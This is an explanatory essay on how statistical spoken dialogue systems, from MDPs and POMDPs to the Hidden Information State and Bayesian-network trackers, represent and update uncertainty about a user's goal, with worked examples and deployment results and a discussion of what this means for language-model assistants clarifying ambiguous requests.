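# What statistical dialogue systems teach about inferring user intent

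## How dialogue systems came to treat user intent as uncertain

A spoken dialogue system carries out tasks for people by talking with them, usually over the telephone. It might find a train or read out a bank balance. Ordinary commercial systems choose one interpretation of each thing the caller says and act on it. Statistical dialogue systems, which researchers began to build around 2000, assign a probability to each thing the caller might want and update those probabilities as the conversation goes on. Researchers took this approach because speech recognisers made errors so often that no program could identify a caller's request with certainty. Language-model assistants, the chatbots and software agents built on large language models, mostly receive typed text and so have this problem less often, but they still have to infer what users want when their words leave it unclear.

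Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reprints a call that shows how much damage a single recognition error could do. Communicator, a flight-booking system from Carnegie Mellon University, asked for the caller's full name, and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". Communicator took this for a place and asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller said "Neither". The recogniser got that word right, but the system apologised for not catching the answer and repeated the question. The caller gave in and said "Georgia". The system then announced a flight *from* Athens and asked where the caller wanted to go. The caller asked to start over and said "Yes" when asked to confirm. The system then asked which city the caller was leaving from, and the recogniser returned "Hilton Ontario" for "Hamilton, Ontario".

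After the first error, the recogniser transcribed four replies in a row correctly. These replies could not repair the conversation without a restart, because the program had already accepted a city and could not return to the possibility that the caller had never named one.

### The parts of a spoken dialogue system

In most spoken dialogue systems, a speech recogniser turns sound into words, usually producing several guesses ordered by likelihood, called the N-best list. In Williams's example, "Book a flight to Austin" is first and "Need a flight to Boston" is second. A language-understanding component converts each guess into a dialogue act, a compact statement of what the speaker is doing, such as flight(to=austin). The destination is a slot, one of the pieces of information the task needs. Each guess also has a confidence score, the probability that it is correct based on this turn alone.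 If Austin has 0.80 and Boston 0.05, the remaining 0.15 covers everything not on the list.

The dialogue manager takes the list, keeps track of the conversation so far and chooses the system's reply, which is also a dialogue act, such as confirm(flight(to=austin)). An output component puts the reply into words, and the system says them aloud using a speech synthesiser or recordings.

Speech recognizers often misheard users. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) put the word error rate at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as cars and public spaces. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken. For whole answers, Williams reports that the top guess in commercial systems running at AT&T was right 77.6% of the time when the question called for a city and state, and 77.7% of the time after the open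 question "How may I help you?". Even for yes/no questions, it was right only 92.1% of the time.

The yes/no figure is the most informative of these. When callers kept to words in the recogniser's list ("yes", "nope" and so on), accuracy was 99.8%. Nearly all the failures came from callers who instead added a detail, changed the subject, objected to an earlier mistake, hesitated, or turned to speak to a colleague. A better acoustic model would have prevented few of these failures.

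### Why flowcharts were fragile

Designers of commercial systems wrote rules by hand to deal with errors. They drew a flowchart in which each box was something for the system to say and each arrow was a condition, often based on the recogniser's top guess and its confidence score. If the score was above some threshold, the system accepted the guess and moved on. Otherwise, it asked again.

A flowchart that looks only at the recogniser's top guess discards useful evidence. Suppose a caller says "Boston", and the recogniser ranks Austin first and Boston second. The caller repeats it, and this time the recogniser ranks Houston first and Boston second. Boston's appearance on both lists suggests that the caller meant Boston, but the flowchart registers only Austin and then Houston. Young's *Still Talking to Machines (Cognitively Speaking)* finds the same fault in the whole chain of components.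 If each component passes on a single answer, it has to decide before it has the evidence available to the others.

The other problem is size. Williams estimates that a designer can think through between 100 and 1,000 dialogue situations. A practical system often has 10^10 or more possible actions, and its possible inputs are unlimited because every N-best list includes real-valued scores. Most situations therefore have no box of their own, and the system responds to a caller in one of them by doing whatever the nearest box specifies. That seems to be roughly what happened to the caller who said "Neither".

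### From Markov decision processes to POMDPs

The first step away from hand-drawn charts still assumed that the system knows the current state of the dialogue. In the late 1990s Levin and Pieraccini proposed treating a dialogue as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward or penalty at every step. Once a designer has described the task this way, an algorithm can search for the strategy that collects the most reward. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, tried this on an air-travel task. They estimated a model of the user from data and trained a learning algorithm on dialogues with the simulated user. The algorithm found a fairly complex strategy, similar to one that several research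 groups had designed by hand.

But an MDP has to know its current state at every turn, and a system that mishears a fifth of its input does not know what the caller has told it. Young and colleagues report that the MDP approach lost momentum for this reason. Others had already asked for uncertainty to have an explicit place in the model. Young and colleagues trace that demand to Pulman in 1996, and several groups soon afterwards built conversational systems on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts bear on one another. What remained was to join the two ideas, planning ahead and admitting uncertainty. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, does both. It has these parts:

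| Symbol | What it stands for | In a flight-booking system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *S* | States, which the system cannot observe directly | The trip the caller wants, what the caller really just said, the relevant history |
| *A* | Actions | Asking for a city, confirming a city, printing a ticket |
| *T* | Transition probabilities: how the state changes after an action | The caller's goal usually stays the same; the caller's next words depend on the question |
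| *O* | Observations | The N-best list and its confidence scores |
| *Z* | Observation probabilities | How often the recogniser outputs "Austin" when the caller says "Boston" |
| *R* | Rewards | +10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one, −1 for each question |
| γ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a reward counts if it comes later |
| *b*₀ | Initial belief | How likely each trip is before the caller speaks |

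At every turn the system holds a belief *b*, where *b*(*s*) is the probability that the true state is *s*. After each observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. A policy π maps each belief *b* to an action π(*b*). The best policy has the highest expected total reward, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on to the end of the conversation. The system does not have to settle on a single interpretation of what the caller wants. Boston can be the most likely destination under two different beliefs that lead to different actions, because its probability is 0.95 in one and 0.4 in the other.

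*Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) was probably the first paper to apply this to spoken dialogue. They described their approach as inverting the usual notion of state. The state became what the user wanted, which the program could only infer, rather than a record of how far the program had got with the booking, as in earlier systems.

### What the first small systems showed

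Roy and colleagues worked with Flo, a prototype nursing-home robot that could tell the time, read out television and medication schedules, and drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. The model had 13 states and 20 actions, half of which were questions and confirmations. A correct action earned 100 points. The penalty was about one point for a question, about 100 for most wrong actions, and more for driving off at the wrong moment, because that does more harm than irritating someone.

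The microphone was on the robot, Flo, some way from the speaker, and the recogniser's output was often close to nonsense. In one exchange, a user wanted Flo to go to the bedroom. The recogniser transcribed the first request as "flo go to the that pretty good what", and Flo asked where to go. The recogniser transcribed the answer as "flo that that hello be". The entropy of Flo's belief about what the user wanted, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose from 0.86 to 1.84, and Flo asked the user to confirm the place. The recogniser transcribed the reply as "flo the bedroom any i". Entropy fell to 0.19, and Flo drove to the bedroom.

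Over 100 simulated dialogues, the POMDP manager averaged 230.7 points per dialogue and a conventional MDP manager averaged 49.7, with far more variation. Three people then tried both managers on the robot. They had 0.10, 0.10 and 0.18 errors per request with the POMDP, and 0.55, 0.83 and 0.36 with the MDP. The difference was smallest for the third person, whom the recogniser understood best and with whom the two managers earned nearly the same reward per action. Roy and colleagues called the user test preliminary and their system overly cautious, because it kept asking until it was completely certain. They also warned that its behaviour depended heavily on numbers they had set by hand.

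A group working at Microsoft Research in China built the next system, a guide to the Forbidden City in Beijing. In *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2001) analysed a version covering two places, a hall and a gate, which a visitor could ask to see or ask about. Its 40 states combined eight possible intentions with five conditions of the system, such as a silent user or a recogniser that had picked up someone else's conversation. They compared several planning methods. One planned as if the user's intention would be fully visible, which made asking about it pointless. In 10,000 simulated steps, this method never asked the user to repeat a request or to say what they wanted. It offered guesses for approval 4,454 times and carried out 1,383 correct requests. The method that accounted most fully for uncertainty asked for a repeat 1,011 times and for the user's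 intention 2,534 times, and carried out 3,952 correct requests.

Williams and Young gave the approach its standard form in a 2007 article. They split the hidden state into the user's goal, the user's latest action and the dialogue history. Their test system booked travel between three cities and had 1,944 states, the product of six possible trips, nine dialogue histories, 18 possible user actions and a two-valued marker for the first turn. The simulated recogniser returned a single guess with no confidence score, so the POMDP's gains came from weighing evidence across turns. It beat an MDP that kept only one guess about the user's goal, and the margin widened as the error rate rose. It also beat three hand-written strategies of the kind found in commercial systems. Williams, Poupart and Young's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*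 added the confidence score to the model as a continuous part of each observation.

These results call for caution because, apart from the three people who talked to Flo, the users were simulated. In the Flo and tour guide experiments, the simulator drew its behaviour from the same model that the planner had used, so the planner had the correct probabilities for its test users, which it will not have for the public. The experiments do show that if the model of the errors is right, keeping the whole belief improves performance, and that the improvement grows as recognition gets worse.

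### Why exact solutions were out of reach

A policy has to specify an action for every possible belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Exact algorithms use conditional plans, each of which specifies an action to take now and which plan to follow after each possible observation. The number of candidate plans grows very quickly. With the tour guide's 18 actions and 25 observations, and only two plans available for the following turn, there are 18 × 2^25 candidates, or about 604 million. The algorithms can discard most of them as inferior, but on problems like this the number of candidates grows faster than the algorithms can reduce it.

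Zhang and colleagues found that every exact algorithm failed on their 40-state model. Roy and colleagues had already run into the same problem with fewer states. Their exact solver took 729 seconds on a reduced, seven-state version of Flo, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the MDP, and could not finish the 13-state version. They instead used an approximation that replaced the full belief with its most likely state and its entropy.

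Real services are many orders of magnitude larger. Young and colleagues estimate that the states, actions and observations in a moderately sized system can each number more than 10^10. At 10^10 states, a table of transition probabilities for one action would have 10^20 entries. POMDPs became usable only through approximations of the belief, the policy or both. Two systems that relied on such approximations answered calls from the public on Pittsburgh's bus-information line in 2010.

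### Three reasons for not knowing what a user wants

When a caller says "Book me a flight to Boston", the recogniser may output "Austin", giving the system the wrong message. Even if every word is recognised correctly, the request doesn't specify the day of travel. The caller may also be waiting to see the fares before choosing between Friday and Saturday, in which case there is no settled intention about the day for the system to discover.

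Williams and Young's model represents mishearing, omission and indecision in different ways. Mishearing is covered by the observation probabilities, which give the probability of each recogniser output given what the user said. Omission is covered by the user model, which gives the probability that a person with a given goal would use those words, because many different goals can produce the same sentence. Indecision fits badly, and the closest the model comes to it is the probability that a goal changes between turns.

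The dialogue systems were built to cope with misheard speech, though Young also observes that users are often unclear about their requirements and that recognition errors then make matters worse. The three-city experiment varied the recogniser's error rate and held the user's goal fixed, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that an intention stays the same until the system has dealt with it. The systems used slots to handle omissions. The designer knew in advance that a flight needs a date, so the system had reason to ask for one if the date slot was empty.

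Roy and colleagues point out that with perfect sensing the POMDP policy becomes the same as the MDP policy, and the results for their third user came close to showing this. An assistant that reads typed requests has close to perfect recognition of the words. If the words always determined the user's goal, the approach behind these systems would give such an assistant almost no advantage.

Users' words often leave their goal unclear. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that omissions are not random, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. The assistant may then face several reasonable readings, any of which it could carry out well, so greater skill at the task does not remove the uncertainty. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing what agents can do, gives examples. "Book a flight" lacks the details that a slot-filling system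 would have asked for. "Optimize the code" is harder, since it could mean speed, memory or readability, and no designer has specified in advance which details to ask for.

Some research now addresses users who have not decided what they want. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), the user starts with a general idea that becomes concrete only when the assistant raises relevant options, so the assistant has to help the user find an intention as well as satisfy it. The formal model assumes that the user was already disposed towards whatever intention emerges and does not lose it once it is found. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges that real users may instead form their intentions entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the outcome than a system that only tries to understand what the user said.

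For language-model assistants, users leaving out details or not having decided what they want is probably a bigger problem than mishearing, although an assistant that takes spoken requests can still mishear them. This is an inference from the way requests arrive, and a count of real failures could overturn it. When a caller repeats "Boston", the repetition is fresh evidence because the recogniser may err differently the second time, but typing "optimize the code" twice adds nothing. The recogniser also produces an N-best list of rival readings, whereas an assistant given a typed request has to come up with the alternatives itself.

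## Choosing the set of goals the system can consider

Before a dialogue system can estimate how likely each goal is, its designer has to decide which goals it can consider. Any goal outside that set has a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a zero stays zero however often the caller repeats the request. But a set that includes every goal a caller might have is usually too large to update while the caller waits. Language-model assistants face this conflict in a new form, because nobody has listed their users' goals.

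### How large the set gets

Williams and Young's split of the dialogue state into the user's goal, the user's latest act and the history makes the problem smaller. The recogniser's output depends on what the caller just said, not why, so the model of recognition errors doesn't need to include the goal. The split also lets the system allow for cases where the caller seems to have said one thing but wants another, which are common when the recogniser makes mistakes. Gašić and Young, in *Effective Handling of Dialogue State in the Hidden Information State POMDP-based Dialogue*, keep such combinations and give them a low probability. The history is also uncertain, because the system can't be sure what the caller has said, but it needs few values. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, consider three per slot normally adequate: nothing said, mentioned, and grounded,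 meaning that the caller and system have established the value between them.

Most of the size of the state space comes from the user's goal. Ten slots with ten values each allow 10^10 different goals, but storing a separate probability for each value of each slot takes only 100 numbers. Real slots can have far more values. *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, by Thomson, Yu and colleagues, describes a system for Pittsburgh's bus-information service in which each stop is one of 328,455 pairs of road names. Departure and destination alone therefore allow about 10^11 combinations.

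### What separate slots lose

Storing 100 numbers discards the information that one slot provides about another. Williams's *Incremental Partition Recombination for Efficient Tracking of Multiple Dialog States* gives an example from a telephone directory. The system is already almost certain that the caller wants somebody called Jason. It asks for the last name, and the recogniser scores "Wilson" at 0.60 and "Williams" at 0.10. The directory supplies the prior, the probability of each name before the caller speaks.

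| | Wilson | Williams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recogniser's score | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Prior for the last name alone | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Prior for the full name with "Jason" | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Score × last-name prior | 0.0060 | 0.0050 |
| Score × full-name prior | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

With separate slots, the odds are six to five in favor of Wilson over Williams. With whole names, they are five to three in favor of Jason Williams over Jason Wilson, because the directory has ten people named Jason Williams for every Jason Wilson. Those whole-name odds correspond to probabilities of 0.618 for Jason Williams and 0.371 for Jason Wilson after the update.

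A system that treats slots separately can also assign probability to goals that make no sense. In Young's *Intelligent human interaction* (2010), an imaginary tourist's most likely goals include three hotels, with a combined probability of 0.87, and an Italian restaurant, at 0.08. If the system treated "hotel" and "Italian food" as independent, it would give a hotel with Italian food a probability of about 0.07, although that goal isn't on the list.

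### Grouping whole goals

The Hidden Information State model keeps whole goals and so keeps every link between slots. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, make this affordable by letting goals share a single probability until something in the conversation distinguishes them. They call each group of goals a partition. Their tourist-information system works like this:

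1. At the start, one partition contains every goal and has a probability of 1.
2. The user seems to ask for a bar. The partition doesn't specify a type of venue, so the system splits it into "bar" and "everything else". A table of rules gives bars a prior of 0.4, so 0.4 of the probability goes to the new partition and 0.6 stays behind.
3. The system does the same for the other guesses on the N-best list. If one of them is "restaurant", the 0.6 divides again.
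4. The system updates the probabilities, favouring partitions that fit what the user seems to have said.

In symbols, when a new partition takes a share *q* of the prior probability of an old one whose belief is *B*, the two beliefs become

*qB* for the new partition and (1 − *q*)*B* for what is left of the old one.

The beliefs after a split add up to the old belief. Splitting only prepares the system to tell the goals apart, and the evidence changes these beliefs in the last step.

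The table of rules, called an ontology, also prevents nonsensical goals. A partition gets a food slot only after its type becomes "restaurant", so the system never considers a hotel with Italian food. In one dialogue from Young and colleagues, the system at first mistakes "restaurant" for "hotel". By the fourth turn the two have similar probabilities, and the system asks the user to choose. Meanwhile it has been accumulating evidence for Russian food, and it soon recommends a Russian restaurant without having to go back and undo its earlier mistake.

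### Keeping the number of groups down

Repeated splitting can produce too many partitions to update quickly. Williams considers an N-best list with "Jacob" as a first name, "Jacobs" as a last name and "Jackson" as a city. All three could be true at once, so each can split every existing partition, and one partition becomes two, then four, then eight. In Gašić and Young's simulations, with ten guesses per turn, the time for one update grew from 0.031 seconds early in a dialogue to 1.138 seconds late in a long one. The whole reply, including speech recognition, should take no more than about a second.

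To limit the number of partitions, Williams merges an unlikely partition back into the one it came from, because deleting it would prevent the system from ever recovering the goals inside it. For example, "Jason Wilson" might rejoin "Jason, any other last name", which loses the distinction but keeps the goal. He also merges after each guess on the N-best list rather than at the end of the turn, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Earlier systems could handle only two or three guesses.

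He tested this on a database of 300,000 AT&T staff, with a simulated caller who gave a first name, last name, city and state. The recogniser's top guess was right 70% of the time. Using only that guess, the system found the right person in about 24% of dialogues, which is the chance of all four guesses being right. Using guesses further down the recogniser's list raised this to around 50%. Allowing more partitions helped much less. Each list lacked the correct answer 15% of the time, so all four lists contained it in only about 52% of dialogues, and further gains probably depended more on better lists than on better tracking of the partitions. Williams (2014), in *Web-style Ranking and SLU Combination for Dialog State tracking*, later widened the set of states by running several language-understanding components at once.

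Merging small partitions can lose a likely slot value when its probability is spread over many partitions, each small enough to prune. Gašić and Young therefore add up each value's probability across all partitions and remove the least likely value everywhere. With a limit of 300 partitions, their method earned more reward than a version of Williams's method, and the difference was statistically significant when errors were frequent.

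### A network over slots

The Bayesian Update of Dialogue State model starts with separate slots and adds back the most important links between them. Thomson and Young represent the state as a Bayesian network, with an arrow wherever one variable depends directly on another. Each slot has a variable for the user's goal, one for the relevant part of the user's latest act and one for the history. An arrow from type of venue to food lets the system use information about one to estimate the other.

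Some slots make sense only for certain goals. Thomson and Young give each of these slots a switch with two values, "applicable" and "not applicable". If the user probably wants a hotel, the food slot is probably not applicable. As evidence grows that the user wants a restaurant, the food slot becomes more likely to be applicable.

The system updates the network with loopy belief propagation, an algorithm that passes numerical messages between connected variables until they stop changing much. The answer is approximate if the network contains loops. To speed up the algorithm, Thomson and Young borrow the idea of partitions and apply it to the values within each slot. If the user has mentioned only Chinese food, "Chinese" has its own probability, while Indian and French food are grouped together. In a test with one slot and up to 1,000 values, ten turns of updating never took more than 0.04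 seconds with grouping. Without grouping or other shortcuts, the time grew with the square of the number of values.

Tracking slots separately can require far fewer probabilities than tracking whole goals. With three groups in each of ten slots, there are 59,049 (3^10) combinations but only 30 single-slot probabilities. However, the designer has to choose which links between slots to keep. Young and colleagues' 2013 review describes a network in which food and area both depend on the type of venue but not on each other. Such a network cannot represent that one kind of food is mostly found in one part of town.

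| | Hidden Information State | Bayesian Update of Dialogue State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has a probability | Groups of whole goals | Values of each slot |
| Links between slots | All | A limited number, chosen by the designer |
| Unlikely possibilities | Lose their separate identity when pruned | Keep a probability |
| Change of goal | Normally ruled out | Possible at every turn |
| Learning the model from data | Difficult, because it mixes rules with statistics | Easier, because adjustable probabilities define the whole model |

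Young reports that the network performed similarly to the Hidden Information State system or slightly better, so the choice between them depends more on the task. A staff directory needs whole names, because most combinations of first name, last name and city don't exist. A bus service can treat departure time and destination as nearly unrelated. Designers can also combine the methods. The Pittsburgh system used a network, but within the slot for a stop it formed partitions of road pairs. After hearing "Forbes and Murray", it divided the possible stops into that pair, Forbes with some other road, Murray with some other road, and everything else.

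### Leaving room for "none of these"

In the earlier N-best list, Austin has a probability of 0.80 and Boston 0.05. If the designer drops the remaining 0.15 and rescales the rest, Austin rises to 0.94 and Boston to 0.06. If the caller said "Houston", the system now cannot understand them on this turn and is more confident in a wrong answer.

The Hidden Information State model prevents this with what Young and colleagues call a null action, which stands for everything the user might have said that isn't on the N-best list. The model also has an "everything else" partition for goals that nobody has mentioned. When the caller finally says "Houston" clearly enough for the recogniser to list it, the system can split Houston off from that partition.

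"Everything else" is most useful when the system also records what it has excluded. Gašić and Young describe a system that offers a cheap restaurant called Char Sue to a user, who then asks for an alternative. In the original model, the probability might move to "cheap restaurant" or just "restaurant", and a database search for either could return Char Sue again. They therefore create an explicit partition for "not Char Sue" whenever they create one for Char Sue. This also lets users ask for Thai or Indian food, or for a hotel without four or five stars. If the system knows only that the user wants a Chinese restaurant outside the centre, and there isn't one, it can reply that all the Chinese restaurants are in the centre without asking which other area the user had in mind.

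None of this helps with a type of goal that the designer left out. In the Pittsburgh system, "everything else" covers every unmentioned pair of roads, including pairs that never meet, but not a complaint about a driver. If a caller makes such a complaint, the system can only spread its belief over journeys that the caller doesn't want. Besides a remainder within each slot, the system therefore needs a way to recognise that the whole request is outside its task, perhaps so that it can pass the call to a person.

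### When users change their minds

The basic Hidden Information State model assumes that a user has one goal for the whole dialogue. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means that old evidence keeps its full weight. Suppose the only choices are Chinese and Indian food, and each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the recognised food by eight. After three answers of "Chinese", the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of Chinese food. A user who then changes to Indian food has to ask for it three times just to bring the odds back to even.

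Thomson and Young's network includes a probability that the goal changes at each turn. If this is 5% in the same example, two requests for Indian food are enough to raise its probability to about 0.81. However, errors also have more influence. If the user still wants Chinese food and the recogniser mishears one answer as "Indian", the probability of Indian food rises to 0.33, compared with less than 0.02 if the goal were fixed. So the designer has to judge whether users change their minds more often than the recogniser mishears them.

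There is rarely enough data to estimate a separate probability for each possible change in the user's goal. *Optimisation for POMDP-based Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) assumes that a change from Indian to Italian food is as likely as one from Chinese to French. "Don't care" and "not applicable" have their own probabilities. The probabilities can also depend on what the system has just told the user, for example that no restaurant serves the food they asked for.

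Pruning is a crude substitute for modelling changes in the user's goal. Gašić and Young compared limits of 3, 30 and 300 partitions. Three were too few even without recognition errors, since users typically had about four requirements. When the user's goal stayed fixed, 300 partitions did about as well as 30 or slightly better. But when the simulated user sometimes changed its goal after an offer, 30 performed better than 300 at high error rates. According to Gašić and Young, this is probably because pruning discards old evidence and so gives more weight to what the user said recently.

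### Goals that nobody has listed

All these methods start from a designer's list of slots, and a request such as "optimize the code" does not come with such a list. A partial solution is a tracker that writes each slot's value as free text instead of choosing it from a list, so it can record the name of a restaurant that opened last week. But the designer still chooses the slots, so the tracker cannot record a request for a table away from the kitchen unless there is a slot for such preferences.

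A language model can go further and describe the whole goal in free text. This removes the limit on which goals the tracker can represent, but doesn't ensure accuracy. It also brings back the old problem of keeping only one guess, like the top entry of an N-best list. The description gives no explicit probability that the goal has changed, so if a user asks for a blue logo and later mentions green, the model has to infer from the conversation whether green replaces blue or is added to it.

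A language model can assign a probability to any piece of text, so in principle it already has a belief over open-ended goals. However, these probabilities are hard to add up. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) want to train a model to ask questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Measuring that uncertainty exactly would require summing over all possible goals and replies, which they call intractable.

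They avoid the sum by using training tasks in which they know the true goal, *G*. They first rewrite each goal in a standard form. Given the conversation so far, *x*, the model scores the text of *G*. It scores the same text again after a question *Q* and the user's answer *A*. The reward for the question is the improvement:

*R* = (1/*L*) [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

Here *L* is the length of the goal in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Dividing by *L* stops long goals from counting more than short ones.

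Deng and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent completed an average of 15.4% of the tasks without clarification, 17.8% with questions from a small trained model, and 14.9% with questions from the same model before training. Training also reduced how often the model asked, from 4.2 times per task to 1.3. The gain in completed tasks is modest, but nobody had to list the possible goals to get it. The calculation does need the true goal, which is available only during training. With a real user, the model can apply what it learned about when to ask, but it has no list of possible goals and no estimate of how likely the user's goal is to fall outside such a list.

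An assistant can list possible goals by writing several readings of a request before it acts. Suppose it produces 20 readings of "optimize the code", of which 12 concern speed, five memory, two readability and one the cost of running the program on rented servers. Grouping them this way requires deciding which wordings mean the same thing. The partitions suggest keeping two readings together until the difference between them would change what the assistant does.

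The frequencies of these readings add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Asking for more readings helps a little. The Good–Turing method estimates how much a sample has missed from the share of the sample made up of items that appeared exactly once. Here that is one in 20, or 5%. But this estimates the probability that the model's next reading would be new, not the probability that the user wants something else. If the user wants the program to drain less battery and the model never produces that reading, even 1,000 samples won't reveal it, and the estimate may fall close to zero.

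An assistant probably can't use its list of possible interpretations alone to calculate the chance that the user wants something else. It would need records of how often users turned out to want something that wasn't on the list. It also needs to be able to add an interpretation during a conversation. If it asks whether the user wants to improve speed, memory use or readability, and the user replies "none of those, it's the battery", the assistant should add battery use to the list.

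## Updating the belief after each turn

After each thing the user says, a system has to update the probability of each goal it is considering, using a rule that fits on one line. With the right numbers in the rule, the system can sometimes work out what a caller wants from two recognition results that both rank a wrong answer first. When AT&T used the rule on calls from bus passengers in Pittsburgh, it made some kinds of answer more accurate and others less accurate.

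### The update rule

Williams, in *Challenges and opportunities for state tracking in statistical spoken dialog systems*, gives the rule as

*b*′(*s*) = *k* · Σᵤ *P*asr(*u*) *P*act(*u* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

Here *s* is one goal the user might have, *a* is what the system has just said, and *u* is one thing the user may have said in reply. The new belief *b*′(*s*) depends on three numbers:

- *P*asr(*u*) is the recogniser's confidence score for *u*, from this turn alone.
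- *P*act(*u* | *s*, *a*) is the user model: the probability that someone with goal *s* would say *u* after the system said *a*.
- *b*(*s*) is the belief before this turn. At the start of the call, it is the prior.

For each goal, the system multiplies these numbers for every possible *u* and adds up the products. The constant *k* scales the results so that they sum to 1.

The user model connects words to goals. If the system asks "Which route?", a caller who wants the 61A will probably say "61A" and might just say "61". If the system asks "Did you say 61?", the same caller will probably say "no". That answer lowers the belief in 61, even though it names no route, because callers who want the 61 seldom say "no" to that question.

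The update rule follows from Bayes' rule and some simplifying assumptions. Let *o* be the N-best list. The exact update needs *P*(*o* | *u*), the probability that the recogniser would produce this list if the caller said *u*, which is hard to estimate because there are so many possible lists. Bayes' rule turns it into *P*(*u* | *o*) *P*(*o*) / *P*(*u*). *P*(*o*) is the same for every goal, so it becomes part of the constant *k*. Williams treats *P*(*u*) as equal for everything the caller might say, which he admits is not strictly true. That leaves *P*(*u* | *o*), which is the confidence score. He also assumes that the caller's goal stays fixed and that each recognition result depends only on what the caller has just said.

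This last assumption can cause trouble, as an example with invented numbers shows. A caller says "61A" twice, and the recogniser prefers "61" both times. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that callers always name exactly the route they want, and treat all other routes as a single route.

| | 61A | 61 | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Confidence score, both turns | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
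| Prior × score | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Belief after the first turn | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Belief after the second turn | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The products in the third row sum to 0.34, so the system divides each by 0.34. After one turn, the prior and the recogniser cancel out, and the two routes are equally likely. After two, the wrong route, 61, is clearly more likely. Each further repetition multiplies the odds in favour of 61 by 5/3, and after five turns they exceed seven to one.

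This calculation is correct if the recogniser made two separate mistakes. But it may handle this caller's "A" badly and drop it every time, in which case the second list was predictable from the first and adds no information. A correct update would use the probability of the second list given both the route and the first list. If the first list makes the second certain, that probability is 1 for every route, and the belief should stay at 0.44 for each. Most real cases fall between these two extremes.

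The result also depends on the user model. If one in five callers who want the 61A just say "61", hearing "61" is weaker evidence against the 61A, and the beliefs after two turns are 0.41 for the 61A and 0.53 for the 61.

According to Young and colleagues, adding up evidence in this way makes a single error less harmful. They also say that users who repeat themselves will eventually be understood, as long as the correct answer keeps appearing on the N-best list. The example shows that a wrong answer that keeps appearing gains probability in the same way.

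### Two systems in public use

Williams tested the rule on logs from two versions of a bus-timetable system that AT&T ran for a research challenge. The 2010 version took 779 calls in a month and gave times for eight routes. The 2011–12 version took 1,037 calls in about six weeks and covered about 40 routes. Both versions asked for one slot at a time: the route, the departure stop, the destination, and then the day and time if the caller didn't want the next few buses. The system kept a separate belief for each slot.

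Professional transcribers listened to the answers and marked the recogniser's guesses as right or wrong by meaning. "Ingram station" was right for "Ingram bus station", but "downtown" was wrong for "Forbes downtown" because it left out "Forbes". Williams then compared the accuracy of the highest-belief value after each answer with that of the recogniser's top guess for the same answer. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

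| Slot | 2010: answers | 2010: change | 2011–12: answers | 2011–12: change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route | 1,495 | +5.9 | 2,955 | +0.6 |
| Departure stop | 1,197 | −1.4 | 1,656 | +1.8 |
| Destination | 1,148 | −0.9 | 1,592 | +2.4 |
| Day | 175 | +8.6 | 128 | −2.3 |
| Time | 155 | −1.9 | 237 | −3.8 |

Weighting each slot by its number of answers gives an overall gain of about 1.8 points in 2010 and 1.1 points in 2011–12, or roughly 70 more correct answers in each version than the recogniser's top guess would have given. The largest changes are based on little data. The 8.6-point gain for the day comes from 15 answers, and the 3.8-point loss for the time comes from nine.

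The figures also depend on how the answers are labelled and counted. In his earlier paper on the 2010 version, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* (2011), Williams did both differently and reported a loss of 10.8 points for the time and a gain of only 2.0 for the route. Both analyses found gains for the route and day and losses for stops and times, so the direction of the 2010 results is more certain than their size.

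Re-ordering a single N-best list could also bring only a limited gain, because the correct answer was on the list only 5 to 15 points more often than it was at the top. To do better, the system had to combine answers from several turns.

### How the belief and the top guess come to differ

Williams found four ways the value with the highest belief could differ from the recogniser's latest top guess. His examples come from real calls in which the belief was right.

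| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recogniser re-ranking | The confidence score puts a lower guess above the top one | The list has "seven PM" above "seven AM", but "seven AM" gets the higher score |
| Prior re-ranking | A lower guess wins because callers are more likely to want it | "84C" scores higher than "54C", but the prior strongly favours 54C |
| N-best synthesis | A value appears on several lists without being first on the latest | "Highland Ave" is fifth on one list and third on the next |
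| Confidence aggregation | A well-supported value survives a later, doubtful result | After "tomorrow", the recogniser returns several dates with low confidence, and "tomorrow" stays on top |

N-best synthesis was generally the most common and confidence aggregation the least common. Each can also replace a correct guess with a wrong one, and N-best synthesis causes the error in the 61A example.

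### Why tracking made some answers worse

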